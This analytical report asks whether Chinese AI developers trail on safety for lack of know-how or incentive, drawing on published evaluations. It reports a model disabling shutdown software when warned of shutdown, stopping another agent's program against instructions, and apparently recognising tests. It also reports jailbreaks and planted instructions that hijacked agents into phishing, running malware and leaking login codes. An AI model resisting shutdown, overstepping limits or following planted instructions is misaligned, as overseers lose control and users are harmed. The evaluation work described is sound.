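# Do Chinese AI Developers Fall Short on Safety for Lack of Know-How or Lack of Incentive?

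## The question and why the answer matters

Chinese companies build AI models that come close to the best American ones, and they give many of them away. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day the model ranked first on a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The same companies trail on safety. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found DeepSeek's models far easier to subvert than comparable American ones. Chinese developers also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026), which gave no comparable count for American firms.

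Chinese AI developers may fall short on safety because they don't know how to do better, or because they know how but nobody rewards them for it. The answer matters to Western laboratories deciding whether to share safety techniques. If Chinese firms lack knowledge, sharing a technique could make their next models safer. If they lack incentive, they will not use it, and the laboratory that shared it may have helped a competitor without improving safety.

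The consequences reach well beyond China. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also found that 63% of the new adapted models that appeared there in September 2025 were built on a Chinese model. A company that builds on someone else's model inherits its weaknesses. Criminals can download these models too. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

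### The developers

Eight firms matter most. Four are large technology companies with income from other businesses: Alibaba, a listed e-commerce group whose cloud subsidiary makes the Qwen models; Tencent, a listed company that owns the messaging app WeChat; Baidu, a listed search company; and ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok. The other four, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, began as AI start-ups. The hedge fund High-Flyer created and funds DeepSeek. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, also has state investors, and was planning a stock-market listing at the end of 2025.

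Meinhardt and colleagues count all eight among the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. They differ in how much they release. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released their flagships, and ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) says MiniMax has done the same. Baidu's chief executive used to argue for closed models but reversed course in June 2025. Alibaba has moved the other way. According to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), it first withheld the weights of a major model in September 2025. It withheld them again for Qwen4-Max in November 2026, promising smaller versions for download, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Tencent launched its Hy4 model that month and said it would release the weights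 later, with a report on its safety testing.

### How a developer makes a model safe

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text. The model learns grammar, facts and programming from it, along with a fair amount about pathogens and hacking unless the relevant documents have been removed. In the next stage, post-training, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, which teaches it both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers strengthen the refusals by creating jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse) and training the model to resist them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a game of cat and mouse. Developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against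 it, and attackers keep finding new ones.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give real help with a severe harm, such as a biological attack. The tests don't block misuse themselves, but developers use the results to decide how much protection to add or whether to release the model at all. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, based on their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

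A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add two more layers of protection. The first is filters that block harmful material in what users send and what the model returns. They are very effective against ordinary misuse, but they take extra computing power. The second is monitoring users and closing the accounts of those who seem malicious, though someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces is hard to spot. Developers combine these layers because each one lets some misuse through. Even with these protections, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes that sophisticated attackers could still get through about half the time if they had ten attempts.

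Releasing the weights removes much of this protection. People who download a model run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot monitor their use or cut off their access, and they can delete any filter that came with the download. The effects of post-training remain in the weights, but a determined user can undo them by training the model further. Results from dangerous-capability tests on the original model may no longer hold for an altered one. OpenAI addressed this for its own open-weight models by testing versions it had deliberately retrained for harm. If a problem turns up after release, nobody can recall the copies.

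Choosing the training data is the earliest safeguard and the one that lasts best. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material can be ten times as effective against later harmful retraining as defences that developers add after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks used later in training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). No outsider has verified these scores. If they are accurate, the reduction was modest, and the new model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

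### Know-how, incentive and the free-method test

Know-how is the knowledge and skill needed to make and test a safe model. Some of it is recorded in papers, test questions and software, which are easy to share. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab used the British AI Security Institute's Inspect software for its 2025 risk evaluations.

The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or by working beside someone who has done it. Data filtering is a reasonable illustration. The written recipe is short: find the dangerous documents and leave them out. But whether a given virology paper is dangerous depends on context, automatic filters make mistakes, and cutting too much damages the model. A team that has been through this a couple of times has a feel for where to cut that a newcomer probably won't get from the team's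 paper. (Some know-how is neither published nor tacit. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so some of what they could write down stays inside the company.)

A developer's incentives for safety work are the rewards for doing it and the penalties for neglecting it. They can come from law, customers, investors, reputation and the beliefs of its own leaders. These incentives have to outweigh the costs. Filters use chips, testing takes time and specialists, and a model that refuses too often annoys paying customers. These costs matter more to a firm in a price war.

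One way to distinguish a lack of know-how from a lack of incentive is to ask whether a developer would use a working safety method in its next model if someone provided it for free. If it would, the developer lacked know-how; if it wouldn't, the problem is something else, most likely incentives.

"Working" has to mean that the recipient can get the method to work, so it should come with code, data and perhaps some weeks of an experienced engineer's time. Otherwise a willing firm could fail the test just because the paper left out the hard part. "Free" covers the method but not the chips to run it, so a firm might also turn down a method it would use if it had more computing power.

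Nobody has run this experiment cleanly, but published research gives firms know-how in roughly this way, and their behaviour afterwards gives some hints. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes testers at the China Media Project, a research group, who got weapons and drug instructions out of DeepSeek and Alibaba models. For the Alibaba model, they used a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. Leaving such a well-known flaw unfixed suggests a lack of incentive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a firm can know about a flaw without knowing how to fix it without making the model worse at everything else.

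Moonshot's data filtering, however, suggests that know-how was not the obstacle, at least for one method at one firm. The idea was public, and Moonshot released a model that used it. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect such steps at several Chinese firms to a government proposal to ban the export of AI tools for cyberattack. But the proposal is very unlikely to have prompted Moonshot's filtering, because it came out only about a week before the model's launch, and a developer has to filter its data before training on them. Earlier signals from Beijing might have prompted it, or Moonshot's own worry about what its models could now do. We don't know whether Moonshot would have used the same method a year earlier.

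The deeper difficulty is that the two causes reinforce each other. A firm with no reason to work on safety assigns nobody to it, so nobody there gains the know-how that comes from practice. A few years later, its engineers may truthfully say that their model is easy to jailbreak because they don't know how to do better. An outsider would correctly record a lack of know-how but miss that a lack of incentive produced it. Know-how also affects incentive. An experienced team can add a safeguard faster and with less damage to the product, so a weak incentive may be enough to persuade it where a novice team would need a strong one. And a firm that has never tested for dangerous capabilities has no alarming results to persuade its leaders that safety needs work.

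### What sharing a technique is worth

A simple formula helps to show how much turns on the diagnosis. For a single technique and a single recipient, the expected benefit of sharing is

$$B = p \times u \times H - C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the recipient lacks the technique, $u$ is the chance that it uses the technique once it has it, $H$ is the harm that using it would avoid, and $C$ is the sharer's loss from giving away any capability. $C$ is not multiplied by the other terms because the sharer bears that loss even if the recipient never uses the technique for safety.

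The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and do not estimate anything about a real firm.

| | If firms lack know-how | If firms lack incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the recipient lacks the technique, $p$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance it uses the technique, $u$ | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Harm avoided, $H$ | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of capability given away, $C$ | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit, $B$ | 56 − 5 = **51** | 2 − 5 = **−3** |

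The technique and the harm are the same in both columns, but sharing is clearly worthwhile in one and a small net loss in the other. In general, sharing is worthwhile when $p \times u$ is greater than $C/H$, which is 0.05 here.

Because $p$ and $u$ multiply, sharing know-how with a firm that lacks both know-how and incentive does little good until the incentive changes. With $p$ at 0.8 and $u$ at 0.1, the benefit is only 3. If a new law or a demanding customer then raised $u$ to 0.7, the benefit would be 51. This mixed case may well be the realistic one, because a lack of incentive leads to a lack of know-how.

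$H$ and $C$ also vary with the technique. If a developer releases its weights, $H$ is small for a better filter, which protects only the people who use the developer's own service, whereas a better way of filtering training data protects the downloaded copies too. $C$ is large for an improvement in learning from human ratings, because it could easily make a model more useful as well as safer. A format for reporting incidents gives away almost nothing, and with $C$ at zero, even the incentive column is slightly positive. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend engaging with China on topics of this sort, such as incident reporting and risk management frameworks, because doing so need not leak sensitive technical knowledge.

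### Three explanations

A third possible cause is a shortage of computing power. US export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai work under tighter limits than larger companies like Alibaba. Filters and tests use chips that developers could otherwise use for training or for serving paying customers. In the formula, a chip shortage looks the same as a lack of incentive because it lowers $u$, but new laws or worried customers would do much less to fix it.

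The developers may fall short because they lack knowledge, incentives, or computing power, and all three can be true of the same firm. A start-up might skip tests for biological risk because no customer asks for them, and so never hire a biologist. If a regulator then demanded the tests, the start-up would have to find someone to design them and chips to run them on while its next model was still in training.

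## What safety tests of Chinese models have found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from July 2026, is the newest detailed comparison of a Chinese model's safeguards with American ones. The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. The assessment found that it did well against some attacks and badly against others.

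### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts with tools, such as an email account or a calendar. An attacker hijacks one by planting instructions in something the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. CAISI put each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained attacks. It started with 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model for a given task and hiding place, and then measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

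CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, so the ranking is tentative. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

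CAISI wrote 30 cyberattack requests that each stated a malicious purpose, and tried them on GLM-5.2 both plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and when it did answer under a jailbreak, it often gave less useful detail than it would have without one. But it refused none of 10 longer tasks in which it had to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

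It isn't obvious that a model should refuse the 10 tasks, because security professionals do this kind of work legitimately and the tasks included no stated criminal purpose. But criminals can leave out their purpose too, so a safeguard that responds mainly to stated malice will miss attackers who are careful not to reveal it.

Biology was GLM-5.2's weakest area relative to the American models. It answered sensitive biological questions much more often than they did, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the test doesn't show how much GLM-5.2's answers would help someone trying to build a weapon.

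This unevenness could reflect either incentives or know-how, and evidence from one model isn't enough to tell which. A hijacked agent harms the developer's paying customer, whereas the victims of a biological attack are mostly strangers to the developer, so a company responding to commercial incentives would fix hijacking first. A lack of know-how could produce the same pattern, because biological safeguards require biologists, while an AI company already employs most of the people it needs to work on hijacking.

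Two weeks later, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, covering cyberattacks only. One part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone had got it inside. (The simulated network had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.)

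This is a serious finding about Kimi K3, but it doesn't measure a gap between Chinese and American safeguards. The evaluators had turned off the American services' filters to measure what the models could do, so the test doesn't show how those services would have handled the same tasks with their usual protections on.

### DeepSeek

The starkest comparison dates from September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

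Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of these tests the older R1 model tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, against 4% for the American models.

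The most useful American model in this comparison is gpt-oss, because OpenAI released its weights. Comparing it with DeepSeek's models would help separate the effect of a developer's safety work from the effect of releasing a model openly, but NIST's summary gives no separate safety figures for gpt-oss. Ticong reports that American models complied with 5–12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, against 95–100% for DeepSeek. If gpt-oss was part of that test and the range covers each model separately, it complied with at most 12%. That would mean an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks about as well as closed ones, and that DeepSeek's result is not explained by the release of its weights.

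DeepSeek's later V4 Pro model had much the same problem. CAISI's (2026) report on that model covered only capability and cost, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested the model's safeguards in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, they report that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It answered 98–100% of harmful requests under three kinds of attack, none of which needed much skill.

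So DeepSeek had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but attacks could get past those refusals. One of the three attacks was a jailbreak publicly shared for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek may never have checked whether it would, or may have found no acceptable fix. The same two explanations are possible for the old ChatGPT trick that still worked on Alibaba's model. Struppek and colleagues report no results for American models under the same attacks, so their result shows a severe weakness but not how much worse it is than a competitor's.

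In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek-R1, and all 50 worked, as Fortune (2025) reported. The other leading models in the comparison, from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, resisted at least some of the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and DeepSeek has released several better models since. The test matters today mainly because it gave DeepSeek public notice of this problem at the start of 2025.

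### Tests by Chinese evaluators

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks AI safety in China and tests models itself, offers the best check on whether the gap appears only in American evaluations. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers Chinese and American models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

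The platform's risk index combines a model's dangerous capabilities with its performance on safety tests, so a very capable model with decent safeguards can score as riskier than a weak model with poor ones. In an early round of results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes in cyber risk, which later came down. The American models were among the most capable available, which should have raised their risk scores, so they must have done well on the safety tests to score low. This is good evidence that Americans did not make up the gap.

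In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to Wagner and Lindblad in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

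The risk index can rise even as safeguards improve if capabilities grow faster. Some of the jump could also come from changes to the platform, since Concordia reported it less than a month after launching the new version. Better misuse safeguards across the industry don't show that Chinese developers are catching up, because American developers may have improved just as much.

A Chinese state-affiliated institute has also found problems. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) rated 15 Chinese models, including nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and only four as lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because CAICT rated no American models, the results don't directly measure a gap between the two countries. CAICT has published most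 of its other results without naming the models, which protects the developers from embarrassment but makes the results much less useful to others.

Chinese researchers have also tried to measure how close models come to causing severe harm. For each of seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable level of risk. In their earlier results, no recent frontier model crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work and adds practical ways to reduce the risks. These tests are only weak evidence about the gap in safeguards, because a model can stay below a red line if it isn't capable enough to be very dangerous, even if its developer has done little to safeguard it.

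The most recent Chinese test was of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, checking whether it went beyond the user's instructions, evaded human oversight or improperly influenced people. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

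The remaining problems mostly appeared when the model was trying to finish a task. In 39% of tests, it disabled the software meant to shut it down after being warned that a shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, so the model can evidently comply, but does not do so reliably without that instruction. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it.

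Fangcun took no money, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its test more credible than a commissioned one would be. Its main reservation is that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the model may behave differently in ordinary use. If models behave better when they suspect a test, some of the improvement over earlier versions could come from better recognition of tests.

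Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that his company had not found safety problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to highlight problems common to large models. The newspaper also reported that V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. A state newspaper has an obvious reason to prefer that message, but Li's claim is plausible for loss of control. Concordia found that this side of safety had stagnated, which is at least consistent with no country's developers having solved the problem.

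### Is the gap real?

Sceptics think the American results overstate the gap because the evaluators have national interests, most of the prompts are in English, and the tests compare Chinese models run without added filters to American services that have them.

CAISI, the US agency that tested DeepSeek, has a clear national interest in the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the renamed centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency with this mandate may choose tests on which American models look good, and its political superiors will publicise the results that suit them.

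However, CAISI's record since then makes its measurements harder to dismiss. It reported that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2, which it would have been unlikely to do if its only purpose were to make Chinese models look bad. It also looks for flaws in American products. OpenAI says CAISI found a way to take over one of its agents that worked about 50% of the time. Testers outside the US government, such as FAR.AI's researchers and Concordia, have also found the same weakness. National interest probably affects which results get attention more than it affects the numbers.

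A developer that writes most of its safety training in Chinese may produce a model that refuses dangerous requests well in Chinese but badly in English. There is some evidence that language changes how DeepSeek's models behave, though on a different subject. According to Ticong, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. These figures don't measure how well the model refuses dangerous requests in either language.

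Even if Chinese models turned out to be much safer in Chinese, their weak refusals in English would still be a real risk, because people all over the world use these models. But such a finding would suggest that developers lack incentive more than know-how, since a developer that can train robust refusals in one language has most of the know-how to do it in another. Putting the same requests to the same models in both languages would be an inexpensive and informative test.

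The strongest objection is that the tests compare bare weights with filtered services. CAISI acknowledges this in its GLM-5.2 report. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, to match what someone hosting the model would get, but tested the American models through their developers' services with the usual filters on. It warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might have produced different results.

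A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model under attack would answer a share $r$ of harmful requests by itself, and that a filter catches a share $f$ of those answers. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer) is then

$$A = r \times (1 - f)$$

With no filter, $f$ is zero and the attack success rate is $r$, so DeepSeek's 94% in the 2025 test measures the model alone. The American 8% might measure a model and a filter together. If the filter caught half of the harmful answers, the American models alone would have answered 16%. If it caught 80%, they would have answered 40%. The filter would have to catch about 91% to account for the whole difference, since $1 - 0.08/0.94 \approx 0.91$.

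Filters that good may well exist for ordinary misuse, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out the sceptics' explanation, but two pieces of evidence count against it. People can run gpt-oss without any OpenAI filter, so if it was among the American models that answered at most 12%, the gap is mostly due to the models themselves. FAR.AI's researchers also got answers to 98–100% of harmful requests through DeepSeek's official service for developers, so any filter DeepSeek ran there did almost nothing against these attacks.

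The objection is probably stronger for GLM-5.2. Its higher rate of answers on biology might shrink if CAISI tested Z.ai's own service, or compared the bare model with gpt-oss. But tests through a hosting service can also reflect the provider's behaviour. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, warned that this was true of some of the refusal figures in its test of Kimi K3. A model that looks safe on one company's servers may therefore be less safe on another's.

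The fair comparison depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to estimate what criminals can do with a Chinese model should test the bare model, because criminals can download its weights. To judge a developer's skill, the evaluator should compare bare models with bare models and services with services. The safety results that DeepSeek published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025 give separate figures for the bare model and the model behind its filter. If American and Chinese developers all published both figures, this part of the dispute would mostly go away.

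The claim that Chinese models are far behind on every kind of safety was reasonable given the DeepSeek results, but it is too sweeping after GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack and most malicious cyber requests. A contributor to Just Security, for example, proposes that the US government set standards for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and argues that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. GLM-5.2 would probably still struggle with a strict standard on biology.

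The evidence supports a real gap in safeguards against misuse. The gap is much larger for DeepSeek than for GLM-5.2, and it is probably somewhat smaller than the headline figures suggest. The evidence for a gap on loss of control is thin.

### Where the gap is wide, narrow or unmeasured

| Area | Size of the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, DeepSeek | Wide | 94% against 8% in 2025 (NIST); 98–100% through DeepSeek's own service in 2026, with no American comparison (Struppek and colleagues) |
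| Sensitive biological questions | Wide, but filters may account for part of it | GLM-5.2 answered much more often than American models, and other Chinese models more often still (CAISI) |
| Openly malicious cyber requests | Probably narrow for GLM-5.2 | It refused most of them, with or without a public jailbreak (CAISI) |
| Long tasks that involve building cyberattacks | Unclear | GLM-5.2 never refused (CAISI); Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it, but the evaluators had turned off the American filters (UK AISI and CAISI) |
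| Agent hijacking | Wide for DeepSeek in 2025, narrow for GLM-5.2 in 2026 | DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions (NIST); no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but closed American models held out longer against tailored ones (CAISI) |
| Loss of control | Possibly narrow, poorly measured | V4.1 Flash improved but still disabled shutdown software in some tests (The Straits Times); it reportedly came close to closed models in several areas (Global Times) |
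| Refusals in Chinese compared with English | Unmeasured | The American tests rely mainly on English prompts |
| Chinese services compared with American services, both with filters | Largely unmeasured | CAISI ran the Chinese models without filters (CAISI) |

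## What Chinese developers publish and promise

Outsiders can test a model after its release, but only the developer knows what tests it ran beforehand, and Chinese developers rarely disclose this. They still trail the top American laboratories in transparent testing for severe risks, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), an essay that is otherwise optimistic about one Chinese developer.

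### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis's October 2026 count is the broadest evidence of how rarely these developers publish safety results. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by the eight developers described earlier and StepFun, another start-up. The Indian Express reported that 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result, and that only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch.

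Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched their technical reports, release notes and model cards (developers' descriptions of new models). To count, a document had to give a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the firm had tested the model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

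That last rule lowers the percentage. A firm that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest scores 12.5%, even though it tested the version most able to do harm. Firms also name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank them on safety.

The findings about leading models are harder to dismiss. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Inferential Gap found no safety results in the launch documents of recent models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Baidu, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had made the same complaint about DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 model, whose documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests.

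The count includes no American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but the American percentage might also be low if SemiAnalysis counted every small and experimental model. Counting only flagship models, with the same rules for both countries, would give a fairer comparison.

It also measures what firms publish, not what they test, as Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, makes clear. If firms test a share $t$ of their releases and publish results for a share $d$ of those they test, then

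$$t \times d = 0.036$$

Firms would have published 3.6% of their results if they tested every release, but 36% if they tested only one in ten. Counting published results doesn't reveal how many releases they tested. This matters to anyone considering sharing a technique, because a firm that tests everything in private already has people who know how to test.

### The promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to explain how they would assess severe risks, to define which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. They were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

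Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese AI developer among the original signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. More Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. The companies promised to appoint someone to lead safety work, set up specialist teams, and have experts try to break their models before each release or update. They also promised to secure their data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and research frontier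 safety.

Singer finds much of the same language in the two sets of promises. The one large difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, while the Chinese pledge has none. The Chinese pledge says more about protecting data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source releases. It also has state backing, because CAICT, which led the effort, belongs to China's industry ministry. Earlier recommendations from the same alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, so signatories had some reason to take the pledge seriously.

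However, its wording requires companies to do little about severe harm. The section on testing prioritizes a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do everything in that section without checking whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

CAICT and several research institutions presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) adds promises to assess how people could misuse AI in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but that may mean little because the published text lists no signatory companies.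 The text presents the framework as an initiative of the network's members, and CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to implement it.

### What the firms have done about them

Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline. Inferential Gap reports that a public tracker found no evidence that the company had acted in any of the five main areas by February 2025, yet it later told prospective investors that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed at Seoul. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business all lacked a public safety framework at the end of 2025, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk.

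Many Western companies broke their promises too. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, found that most of the 16 companies had not met every part of them, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. This standard doesn't distinguish a company that published an incomplete framework from one that published nothing. Still, Meta and xAI could hire from the same pool of specialists as the American companies that did better. Their failures suggest that a company can break such promises without lacking know-how, so Z.ai's broken promise is weak evidence that it lacked know-how.

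The Chinese pledge is harder to assess because little of it is measurable. By May 2026 more than 20 companies had signed, but Inferential Gap found that they had not publicly detailed how they were meeting it. In July 2025 CAICT, which led the pledge, had said that foreign participants at the Shanghai conference thought highly of China's push for voluntary commitments from leading firms and of its results. The lack of published test results doesn't clearly break the pledge, since its transparency section asks companies to disclose their safety measures and their models' limits and risks, but not test scores.

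CAICT has done only a little to fill the gap. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's safety benchmark includes topics such as whether a model seeks power, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination (models making things up). For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI. Registration is voluntary, so companies with poor safeguards can stay away.

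### What the firms say they do

DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models to find weaknesses, and is developing internal systems to manage risk. It uses specialised training data to align its models with human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with some problems in its data. It admits it cannot guarantee that its models will never give false information. Arab 48 points out that describing a policy is different from publishing a result for a particular model.

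But DeepSeek has published unflattering results. Lingua Sinica found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" solved the problem. The China Media Project's testers got their weapons and drug instructions through DeepSeek's own website, where this system was presumably running, so it was evidently not very reliable.

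In the 2024 pledge, Alibaba and Tencent promised to have a safety lead, a specialist team and expert testing before each release. Tencent's launch post for Hy3 contained no safety results, so its promised safety report on the next model, Hy4, will be worth checking for results on biological or cyber risks.

ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility. The department grew out of a data team, and most of the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Some of that work may make models safer, but none of it is clearly testing for severe harm.

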